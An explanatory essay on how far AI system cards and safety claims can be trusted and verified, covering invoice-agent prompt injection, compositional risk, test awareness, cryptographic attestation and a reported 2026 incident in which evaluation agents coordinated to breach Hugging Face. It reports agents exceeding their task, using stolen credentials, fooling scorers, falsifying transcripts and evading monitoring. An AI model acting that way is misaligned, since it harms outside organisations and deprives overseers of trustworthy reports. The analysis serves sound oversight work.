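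If a card reports a failure rate of "0%" without the number of trials, readers can't tell how high the failure rate could be. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This limit is 9.5% for 30 trials, about 1% for the 300 invoices, and 0.1% for 3,000 trials.

Claims that a developer has removed a capability deserve similar caution. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that researchers recovered most of the hazardous capabilities that "unlearning" had supposedly removed from language models.

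### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Accurate descriptions of every tool in a system can still miss a danger that comes from combining the tools. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns about one such combination, in which an agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send email.

An instruction hidden in an invoice can work because language models follow instructions in the text they process. The finance manager's request, the vendor's instructions and the contents of the invoice all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the units of text it reads), and the model can't reliably distinguish instructions that have authority from those that don't.

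Willison lists about 20 products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT, in which people have demonstrated such attacks. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. But a vendor can do this only for a combination it controls. If the finance manager connects the invoice agent to another company's web search tool, neither vendor has tested the combination. Even a request for an image can carry data to an outside server.

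Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, expresses the problem mathematically. A rule (*S*, *T*) means that a system with all the capabilities in *S* also gains those in *T*. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, contains everything that the system can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. For the invoice agent, let *a* be reading accounts, *s* receiving strangers' text, *m* sending mail and *f* the forbidden result, a leak. There is one rule, ({*a*, *s*, *m*}, {*f*}), so:

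cl({*a*, *s*}) = {*a*, *s*}

cl({*a*, *m*}) = {*a*, *m*}

cl({*s*, *m*}) = {*s*, *m*}

cl({*a*, *s*, *m*}) = {*a*, *s*, *m*, *f*}

Any two of the capabilities are safe together, but all three allow a data leak. Likewise, an agent that can only read accounts and another that reads strangers' text and sends mail would each pass a separate check, but would allow a leak when they work together. Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have known about this kind of problem for decades. Checking each component separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

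Spera also found that 42.6% of multi-tool tasks in two public collections had at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests such combinations are common, though not that many are dangerous. If someone has listed all the capabilities and rules, software can quickly compute the closure and show what the system could reach. But if nobody included the rule for a leak, the software would find the invoice agent safe. Spera works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on the method.

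A simpler approach is to limit which capabilities an agent has at once. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" recommends that, within one session, an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrustworthy inputs, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. The rule is meant to apply until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse hidden instructions.

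The invoice vendor could follow it by splitting the work into two sessions. In the first, the model opens an invoice and extracts the number, amount and due date, with no access to the accounts or email. In the second, it consults the accounts and sends the reminder, but receives only those three values, not the invoice text. A stranger could still supply a false due date, but could no longer get a sentence into the second session. Describing this design is much more useful than calling the system "secure", because an engineer can check whether the software is built that way.

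### After the description is written

Most AI products change often, and a test result may no longer hold after a change. The laboratory that trained the invoice agent's base model may have tested how well that model refuses dangerous requests. The vendor then trained it further on invoices, which can weaken such refusals even if nobody intends it. The laboratory's card would still be true of the original model, but it may not be true of the modified one the finance manager is buying.

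Small updates can add up to a problem that no single update would cause. Suppose in July the vendor lets the agent remember documents from earlier jobs, and checks that it recalls them correctly. In August the vendor lets the agent attach files to emails, and checks that the files arrive intact. Both updates pass their checks, but the agent can now attach one customer's remembered invoice to another customer's reminder. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) relates such failures to an old problem in software engineering, where separately tested features interact badly. It argues that research on AI agents has mostly looked at one component of the harness at a time, not at how components interact as they change.

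The buyer can also change the configuration, for instance by connecting a new tool or no longer requiring a person to approve each email. The vendor may never know about these changes, so it can't keep a description of her installation up to date.

A safety claim can go out of date even if the system doesn't change. A new trick for hiding instructions may defeat an agent that resisted every trick known in March. A model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do without it, also depends on what other models and defences exist. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported low marginal risk from open models that automatically find software vulnerabilities, and substantial marginal risk from those that generate non-consensual intimate images. Either judgement could become wrong even if the models stay the same, which is a good reason to put an expiry date on such claims.

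### What Rice's theorem rules out

Software cannot always avoid these difficulties by examining an agent's code. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, shows that no program can work out everything a program could do for all other programs.

The theorem covers any property that depends on what a program does rather than on its code. Suppose a set of programs *C* contains both or neither of any two programs that always give the same results. An algorithm can then correctly decide for every program whether it belongs to *C* only if *C* contains all programs or none. Some programs never output a customer's account number and others do, so no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it ever outputs one.

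Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply this to agents that can run any computer program. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program *p* and, if *p* ever finishes, runs a dangerous program *q*. The agent is unsafe exactly when *p* finishes, so a perfect safety checker could determine whether any program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible, so no perfect safety checker can exist.

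They also show that any checker that always gives an answer must be wrong about some agent. That agent contains a copy of the checker and uses it to check itself. If the verdict is "safe", the agent runs the dangerous program, and if it is "unsafe", the agent runs a harmless one.

Real computers have limited memory and real agents eventually stop, so the question is decidable in principle. Franco and Gershenson show that it is still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

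Their title is broader than these results. The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but people can still prove that a particular program has a particular property. They can also design programs to make the proof easy. A checker that rejects anything it can't prove safe would never approve a dangerous program, though it would also reject some safe ones.

The invoice agent's mail tool could refuse to send email to any address that isn't on the customer list. This check takes a few lines of code, which an engineer can verify without predicting what the language model will write. If the mail tool is the agent's only way to send anything out, and the agent can't edit the list, no hidden instruction can make it email anyone who isn't on it. The agent in Franco and Gershenson's proof needs a tool that runs arbitrary programs, which the invoice agent doesn't have. If the vendor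 added such a tool with internet access, the agent could send data out without going through the address check.

However, the proof supports only a specific claim about email addresses, which is much narrower than saying the agent is safe. The agent could still send a rude message, or reveal one customer's debts to another customer on the list.

### A claim with conditions

A vendor's statement about safety can be both true and useful if it includes the conditions under which it holds. The statement should name the configuration, the threat, the effort that went into the test, the result and an expiry date.

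METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers two threats: the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. METR had previously found that small improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create either danger. It extended this finding to Codex-Max because, it said, there were no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or affordances (what it can access and do). Readers can therefore see which assumption would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. METR also gave a range for the model's time horizon, from 75 to 350 minutes, with a best estimate of 2 hours and 42 minutes.

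For the invoice agent, a claim about hidden instructions might look like this:

```yaml
configuration:
  agent_version: 2.3.0
  base_model: otherlab/small-4b
  tools: [open_invoice, search_accounts, send_reminder]
  email_recipients: customer list only
  human_approval: none
threat: >
  A customer who can submit an invoice hides instructions
  in it to obtain another customer's account details.
test_effort:
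  testers: two employees of the vendor
  hours: 80
  attempts: 600
  knowledge: testers had read the agent's instructions
result:
  successful_attempts: 3
not_tested:
  - instructions hidden in images
  - attacks spread over several invoices
tested_on: 2026-09-15
valid_until: 2026-12-31
void_if: anything under "configuration" changes
```

The finance manager can do more with this claim than with "never discloses account details", though it is less attractive. The testers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 1.5%. If she expects ten such attacks a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%, or 14% at the upper end of the interval. These figures are rough because a real attacker could skip the tricks that fail and repeat one that works. They still suggest that she should have someone approve each email, at least for customers who also send her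 invoices.

The threat entry has to identify who could be hurt. Franco and Gershenson observe that two people may agree a program is safe because neither notices any effect, while it harms a third. Here, the vendor and the buyer agree on the purchase, and the person at risk is a customer who may never hear of it.

The firm's software can check part of this claim automatically, by comparing the configuration with what is installed and flagging the claim after 31 December or when someone adds a tool. It can't determine whether the threat is the one that matters to the firm, or whether 80 hours of testing was enough. A buyer who handles a few small bills might accept that much testing from the vendor's own staff, but a hospital that puts patients' names on its invoices should probably want more hours and independent testers.

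## Has published documentation made AI systems safer?

There is little direct evidence that published documentation has made AI systems safer. Developers writing a card could run a test or fix a fault they would otherwise have ignored, and buyers who read it could choose another product or supervise the documented one more closely. Users could also learn about a possible failure from the card before it happens. The experiments on writers and readers described below measured wording, errors or downloads, not harm.

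Published warnings did not prevent one real attack. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6, which contained several relevant warnings. Two days later, agents running that model and an unreleased one broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### Does writing a card change what developers do?

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It shows the model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each section, and lists any empty sections when the user exports the card. DocML was meant to get developers thinking about ethics while still building the model.

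The researchers recruited 16 people who had shared at least one model before and gave each a notebook with a poor model card. Half, chosen at random, used DocML. Participants had about 20 minutes to pick one of two models and improve its card, then another 20 to build a new model and update the card. Three of the eight DocML users added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and none of the other eight did. This is weak evidence, because even if the tool made no difference, there was a one in ten chance that all three would have been in the DocML group.

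The researchers had also secretly made the card disagree with the code in three places. In total, DocML users corrected 9 of the 24 errors they were given, and the other participants corrected 10 of 24. The prompts may have led people to write about a new subject, but they didn't make the existing text more accurate.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to study nudging, because both groups had just heard about model cards. The study compared only documents, so it can't show whether anyone who wrote about race then removed it from the model. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, since it involved small models in notebooks rather than agents or long system cards.

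At a large laboratory, the internal document may matter more than the public one. The safeguards chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is a public summary of a longer internal report, which informed the company's Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the decision to release the model. The people who decided had the internal report, so they could have reached the same decision if OpenAI had published nothing.

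### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Safety tests clearly changed this release, but publication had no visible part in the decision. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and acted before it would normally have published a system card.

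Publication may still have had an indirect influence. If OpenAI had released the model, California law would have required it to publish a transparency report, and few companies want to publish a bad safety result alongside a new product. But its models had also attacked another company two months earlier, which is reason enough to hold back a model that exceeds its scope. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

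Other decisions suggest that OpenAI will stop work on a model even when it has no card to publish. On 25 July it ended all training and use of a research model that it had never meant to release and that had led the Hugging Face attack. In August its tests of GPT-6 Astra couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework. It then paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety overview for Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use.

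A company can run all of these tests and act on them without telling anyone. If publication makes AI systems safer, it must be mainly because outsiders use the information or because the company acts differently when it expects them to see it.

### Do readers act on what they read?

The DocML experiment also tested how well people read documentation, because participants had to compare the card with the code. Across both groups, they corrected 19 of 48 errors (40%). Participants had machine learning experience and the code in front of them, and the researchers had encouraged them to improve the card's accuracy. The finance manager reading the invoice agent's documentation has none of these advantages, so she would probably catch fewer errors.

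None of the studies described earlier measured harm. The 42-card trial counted downloads, and the students who assessed AI Cards rated how usable the scheme seemed.

A better experiment would offer buyers the invoice agent with or without the vendor's results on hidden instructions, then count how many in each group chose to have a person approve each email. If the results raised that share from 30% to 45%, the researchers would need about 160 buyers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than the 16 people who tried DocML. They would also have to measure leaks or assume that approval prevents them.

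People outside OpenAI read the GPT-5.6 card. A preview version was public by late June, when only a few approved customers could use the model. The blogger thezvi concluded in *GPT-5.6*, based on the preview card, that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was too willing to override users' restrictions and had a problem with lying. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* brought some of the same findings to a wider audience. The card also included direct advice to supervise Sol's work as a coding agent, particularly on long jobs. Neither article reports how many customers followed this advice.

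OpenAI itself was in the best position to act. Its technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes an alert on 27 June, when the preview card was already public. Responders traced the alert to agents that were using an internal service as an improvised message board during a cyber evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

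OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or its significance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. These warnings were much more specific than a paragraph in a system card about overly persistent models. If they didn't stop the evaluations, the card is unlikely to have done so.

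### What GPT-5.6's card said before the attack

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The agents should have been isolated from the internet and from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The counts are approximate because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse the data.

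The table compares the card with the two reports on the incident.

| Subject | OpenAI's card, 9 July | The incident |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the task | Sol took serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely | About 1,200 agents used the message board without permission |
| Credentials | In one case, Sol found stored credentials and used them without permission | Agents used Hugging Face users' credentials that they had found online |
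| Impossible tasks | On one such task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no model had ever solved |
| Hardened targets | Sol couldn't carry out complete attacks on them by itself | Agents reached Hugging Face's production systems |
| Coordination | An outside tester found that Sol was still limited in orchestrating attacks | Hundreds of agents divided up the work |

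The first three rows hold up well as warnings, and the security alert is an especially close match. It occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had tested Sol before release. It followed the same pattern on a small scale, with a model going outside its boundaries to look for a way to complete an impossible task.

The last two rows are more reassuring than the events of July, but they were not necessarily false. GPT-5.6 agents played a smaller part in the attack than the research model. One of them ran code on a Hugging Face server by repeating an attack that other agents had worked out, and the server's controls blocked its attempts to get further. Others copied a small amount of private data. Their actions are consistent with a model that can't complete a difficult attack alone. The card's test results did not cover what Sol could do when a stronger model shared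 its discoveries.

After the incident, OpenAI concluded that agents working together can successfully attack hardened production environments. In late August, the web version of the OpenAI card still had the sentence about hardened targets. OpenAI could defend that sentence as a statement about GPT-5.6 in the original tests, but a security team planning its defences would also need the later conclusion.

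Published accounts of the incident differ on why it happened, which makes it harder to decide what a good warning would have covered. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for answers to their tasks. Fortune (2026) gives a similar account and suggests the models may not have regarded this as cheating. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about the program that scored them, and that some joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. A card that warned about stolen answers would have missed much of what METR describes.

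### Was it the configuration in the card?

The configuration that customers use includes filters that block dangerous cyber requests, instructions that OpenAI's products give a model, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI ran the July agents without these protections, some of which it had removed on purpose to measure the most that the models could do.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the production instructions and software cut the rate of compromise more than a hundredfold. One passage attributes this to the ChatGPT set-up and another to Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The result is plausible, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and production safeguards may do less against a failure nobody has seen yet.

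The attack therefore doesn't show that a customer's copy of Sol would behave the same way. However, the card does cover this setting, since it includes a chart of ExploitGym results. The chart shows how often the models succeeded as they generated more text, but not what else they did while working toward an answer, and in July those other actions were the dangerous part.

The documents also differ on how the test worked. In the card, OpenAI describes a judging agent that confirms whether each successful attack used the intended flaw. The agents in July expected a check like this and put great effort into fooling it, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't implemented it. OpenAI may have scored the card's runs differently or applied the judge afterwards. The test also has 869 tasks in the card but 898 in the technical report. A shared record of each run's version and scoring rule would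 have settled both points.

### The model without a card

The research model that led the attack is a harder problem for documentation than any sentence about Sol, because it had no public system card. System cards accompany products, and this model was a prototype that never became one. It was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few staff used it.

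A card might not have helped Hugging Face anyway, since it wasn't deciding whether to buy the model and had no say in how OpenAI tested it. Hugging Face would have benefited more from a prompt notice that OpenAI's agents had already used its users' credentials in May. California requires summaries of internal risks, but these go to the state, not to other companies.

Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). This case is a weaker test of whether cards predict conduct, because nobody intended to describe how the models would behave in a misconfigured evaluation. It does show that the problem isn't confined to one company. Again,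 one of the models was internal, and the organisations at risk were not the ones choosing a model.

Misconfiguration can also distort test results. If testers believe a model is isolated when it can reach the internet, its score may reflect answers or tools it found online. The developer could then publish that score in good faith with a false description of the test.

### The problem with hindsight

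Warnings in a document are easy to find after an incident, but the GPT-5.6 card also contains many reassuring findings. A reader in early July could have quoted either kind. AISI found no confirmed case in which Sol sabotaged safety research without prompting. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in earlier models.

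Some of the warnings would have pointed to the wrong model. In its cyber tests, AISI recorded attempted cheating in 12% of samples for Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5. Someone who ranked the models by this figure would have worried more about GPT-5.5, which OpenAI doesn't list among the models involved in the attack.

Choosing cases because something went wrong also hides false alarms. Suppose 20 models have cards with similar warnings and one of them causes a serious incident. Anyone who studied only that incident would think the warning was a good predictor, although just 5% of the models with such warnings caused one. Choosing cases this way also makes cards look less useful in another respect, because nobody writes an incident report when a company reads a card, limits what its agent can do and so avoids a leak.

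We can't estimate from the July cases how often cards predict or prevent failures. The cases do refute some stronger claims, for example that a developer that publishes detailed warnings about a model will respond to them in time. To estimate how often cards are right, researchers would have to record each card's predictions before the outcomes are known, and follow models that have no incidents as well as those that make the news.

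OpenAI has started to publish predictions that anyone with the usage data could later check. It takes past conversations with an older model, has the new model write the next reply, and measures how often the reply breaks OpenAI's rules. The GPT-5.6 card forecasts that prohibited sexual content will rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that Sol will misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

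So far the checking has been limited. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it has since changed its method so much that it couldn't fairly compare them with what happened. It says it will prioritize such comparisons in future cards. It reports that serious unwanted actions by Sol rose by a similar amount in simulations and in real internal use, which is encouraging. But this comparison covered separate conversations and coding tasks, not hundreds of agents working together.

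### When a model recognises a test

A test result is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. OpenAI checks for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It uses another model to search for this in the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. OpenAI found slightly more metagaming in Sol than in GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, especially those with impossible coding tasks. It compares a test affected by metagaming to one whose questions the model saw during training.

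Apollo's results seem to show the opposite. In its tests, 16% of Sol's samples included a mention of being in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Both findings can be right, because Apollo used different tests and counted something narrower. A model's reasoning can refer to its score without addressing whether the whole situation is artificial. In AISI's sabotage tests, 3% to 9% of samples showed awareness of testing.

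The effect on a printed result can be large. Suppose the invoice agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and leaks account details at a rate *b* when it doesn't. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, then:

printed leak rate = (1 − *q*) × *b*

The vendor's testers succeeded in 3 of 600 attempts, a printed rate of 0.5%. The true rate depends on how many of the 600 the agent recognised:

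| Share of tests recognised | Leak rate when the agent doesn't recognise a test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 16% | 0.6% |
| 43% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 5% |

The correction is modest at the rates Apollo measured. A model that recognised most tests without mentioning it would be worrying. Apollo could count only what Sol wrote down, and according to the card, a lower figure might mean either that the model is less aware of tests or that its awareness is harder to see.

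OpenAI also measured how well models can control their chain of thought when asked to, for example by avoiding certain words. For chains of about 5,000 tokens, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.4%. Success is still rare, and AISI found no evidence that such control currently defeats monitoring. If the success rate keeps rising, counting how often models mention a test will become less informative.

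Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents in July clearly recognised that they would be scored, and much of their worst conduct was an attempt to fool the scorer. A model may also be careless because it mistakes a real system for a toy one. In one of Apollo's tests, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of the samples where it seemed to recognise an evaluation. A published failure rate can therefore be too high as well as too low.

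Agents may alter the records from which developers calculate their results. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different runs or different copies of the logs, but a reader of a system card would want to know which copy the card's figures came from.

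One remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary use. When OpenAI replayed past conversations, metagaming almost disappeared. Coding work is harder to imitate, because an agent's actions change the files and services around it. OpenAI showed Sol pairs of real and simulated coding sessions and asked it to pick the real one. Sol picked wrong 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable, so the imitation is good but a capable model might still distinguish them.

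OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes further findings on chain-of-thought monitoring, which the company is still investigating, and stresses the need for methods that don't depend on reading the model's reasoning. The card also describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. This suggests that Astra is safer, but it may also mean that the model is better at avoiding detection. In June, before either the attack or the Astra card, METR wrote that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more concerned, because later models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported attempts by its models to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks that ruling out such evasion requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which readers of a system card don't have.

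## How can the claims in a description be checked or enforced?

No single method covers all five tests of a description. A schema validator checks validity, and a digital signature is evidence of authenticity. For accuracy, trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof can show that a model got a stated score, and software can compare a tool's description with its code. Checking completeness and sufficiency depends mostly on people who have access to the system. The buyer can enforce a few claims with very little trust in the vendor, by blocking the actions that would make them false.

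### Signing an agent card

Someone who alters the invoice agent's card before the assistant reads it could redirect the firm's list of debtors to another address. An encrypted connection protects the card only in transit. *Card Signing*, a guide for users of the AG2 agent toolkit, points out that a signature stays with the card, so it can still be checked after a registry or client has stored a copy.

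The vendor's software first puts the card into a canonical form, meaning one exact sequence of characters. Two programs can write the same fields in a different order or with different spacing, and a signature on one version wouldn't match the other. For example, the usual JSON libraries in Rust and Python order fields differently, according to the documentation of Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a library that signs cards. A2A follows RFC 8785, a published standard that fixes both the order and the spacing. The software leaves the `signatures` field out of the signed text because a signature can't cover itself.

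Next, the software computes a signature from this text and a private key that only the vendor holds. It attaches the signature and a short header, which contains the algorithm's name and an identifier for the key (`kid`). The header can also include `jku`, a web address where clients can download the matching public key.

The assistant's software converts the received card back to canonical form, gets the public key and checks the signature. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client in production would look up the `kid` in the set of keys at the `jku` address. This is safe only if the client already trusts that address. Otherwise, a forger could sign a fake card with a new key, point `jku` to their own site and pass the check.

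Most of the protection therefore comes from the client's trust policy. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* lists what the policy has to specify, including whose signatures to accept, which algorithms to allow, and what to do when someone revokes a key or card. The policy also has to cover unsigned cards, because signing is optional in A2A. Clients should verify a signature when there is one, but a forger could avoid this check by deleting the signature, so AG2's client rejects every unsigned card once a developer has turned on signature checking.

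All of these steps can succeed even when the card is false. If the vendor writes "emails only customers on the buyer's list" for an agent that has no such restriction, then signs the card, the signature is still valid. The finance manager could at least use it later as evidence of who made the claim. A card can also be out of date. None of its 14 standard fields is an expiry date, so a signature on last year's card may remain valid for as long as clients trust the key.

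*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that parties other than the vendor sign claims about an agent. The distributor of a skill would sign a credential tied to the agent's identity, and clients would check that credential instead of relying on the vendor's own list. This would prevent a vendor from claiming a skill that no distributor had issued. The signature still wouldn't show that the skill works well or safely. The paper presents a design without performance measurements.

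### Showing only part of a card

A vendor may not want every stranger to see all of its agent's skills and addresses. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), a draft by engineers at Cisco, describes a signed card with fields that the agent can reveal selectively. A registry hashes each such field together with a random value, and the signed card contains only the hashes. To reveal its skills to a client, the agent sends the field and its random value, and the client recomputes the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the skills.

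Hiding fields protects the vendor's privacy but can make a card less complete for the reader. In the draft, the agent's free-text description is always visible, but the vendor can hide other fields, including the provider and login requirements. A client should therefore refuse to delegate work until it has seen the fields it needs. The format also adds an expiry date, which the ordinary card lacks. It is still a proposal, and the draft was due to expire on 1 September 2026.

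### Attesting a test score with trusted hardware

An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what is running inside. As the software loads, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer vouches for. A remote evaluator can compare this hash with the hash of a program they have inspected, and send their test only if the two match.

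*Laminator* (2024) applies this to model cards. Its software runs a test inside an enclave, hashes the model and the test data, and signs both hashes together with the score. The verified results go into `model-index`, the block for scores in a Hugging Face header. If the invoice vendor used Laminator for its 0.97 score on due dates, a buyer's software could check that the test took place and not just that the entry was well formed.

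The largest of *Laminator*'s six test models had 14.7 million parameters and estimated from a photograph whether a person was young. Hashing and signing added 1.27 seconds to a test of about 22 minutes, and the overhead for accuracy claims was at most 0.35% across the six models. These figures exclude any slowdown from running inside the enclave.

That slowdown was severe for the language model tested in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3.1 8B produced 1.84 tokens per second in an enclave on ordinary processors, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU). The paper reports that running the model in the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as on the GPU, but its own prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of using ordinary processors without an enclave.

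To fit the model into memory, they also compressed it to 4 bits per parameter. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though part of the difference came from the two runs' different context sizes. An attested score applies only to the exact version tested, so the vendor shouldn't copy it onto the card of a larger or smaller version.

GPUs with their own enclave mode have since removed most of the overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead below 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Schnabl and colleagues had listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between GPUs and lets a remote user verify the whole setup.

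*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the most advanced trial so far, a test of Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a GPU enclave. The evaluators tested the model without receiving its weights or revealing their prompts to Google. One set of prompts came from the private part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Another, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested for harmful content in a local context. A pilot in 2024 had used five test items and GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

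The arrangement relies on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and employed half of the paper's authors, so the evaluators relied heavily on the chip manufacturers not to help Google see the prompts.

Few buyers can get this kind of evidence yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the programming interfaces of four AI vendors and found that none exposed the GPU's enclave features to customers. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't document confidential inference. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that both are working with cloud companies to introduce it, but calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial".

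### Proving a model's output mathematically

A cryptographic proof can show that particular weights produced a particular output, without anyone having to trust a chip manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret. The difficulty is that these proofs require a lot of computation.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proved test results for several kinds of model. For their language model, which had only 250,000 parameters, each proof took about 46 minutes to generate and less than three seconds to check. Each generated token needs a separate proof, so a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine, although many machines could share the work.

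Later systems handle much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, an existing system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) then proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, 1,000 such proofs would take about 26 hours, and they would cost $64 at the paper's price of 6.4 cents per request.

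Sable's proofs reveal some information about the model, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. The proofs also apply to a version of the model converted to use only whole-number arithmetic. That version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, so a vendor would have to run the converted version for customers too if the proofs are to cover the model they use.

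Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and has proved outputs from a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof covers only one token. Both systems prove a model's output, not its score, so someone still has to mark the answers and confirm that none are missing.

| System | Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Laminator* | Processor enclave | 14.7 million parameters | Up to 0.35% for accuracy claims, excluding the enclave itself |
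| South and colleagues | Zero-knowledge proof | 1.1 million parameters, in a model that generates images | 142 seconds per proof; 46 minutes per token for the smaller language model |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Processor enclave | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the price of a GPU |
| Trask and colleagues | GPU enclave | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size not public | Under 5%, citing a 2023 source |
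| Solberg | Proof that doesn't fully hide the weights | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the computing time |

### What a proven score leaves open

The largest gap is that an attestation doesn't show whether the test was the right one. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The invoice vendor could test its agent on clean, typed invoices and prove a score of 97%, even though the finance manager's customers send photographs of crumpled paper. *Laminator* leaves the quality of the test data to outside certifiers, who would vouch for a dataset separately.

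A vendor can also choose which genuine result to publish. Suppose an agent leaks account details in 5% of attacks. A test of 30 attacks would find no leak 21% of the time. If the vendor repeats the test ten times with new attacks, it has a 91% chance of getting at least one run with no leaks, which it can publish with a valid attestation. Trask and colleagues cite a real case in which a leading laboratory tried 27 private versions of a model on the Chatbot Arena ranking and published the top scorer. Recording every run in a public log when it starts would expose this selection.

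Keeping a benchmark's questions secret prevents a developer from training on them, but makes it harder for readers to judge the questions. A buyer who sees "passed a private safety benchmark" has to trust whoever wrote the benchmark. The benchmark's owner could help by publishing sample questions, the range of subjects covered and the marking rules.

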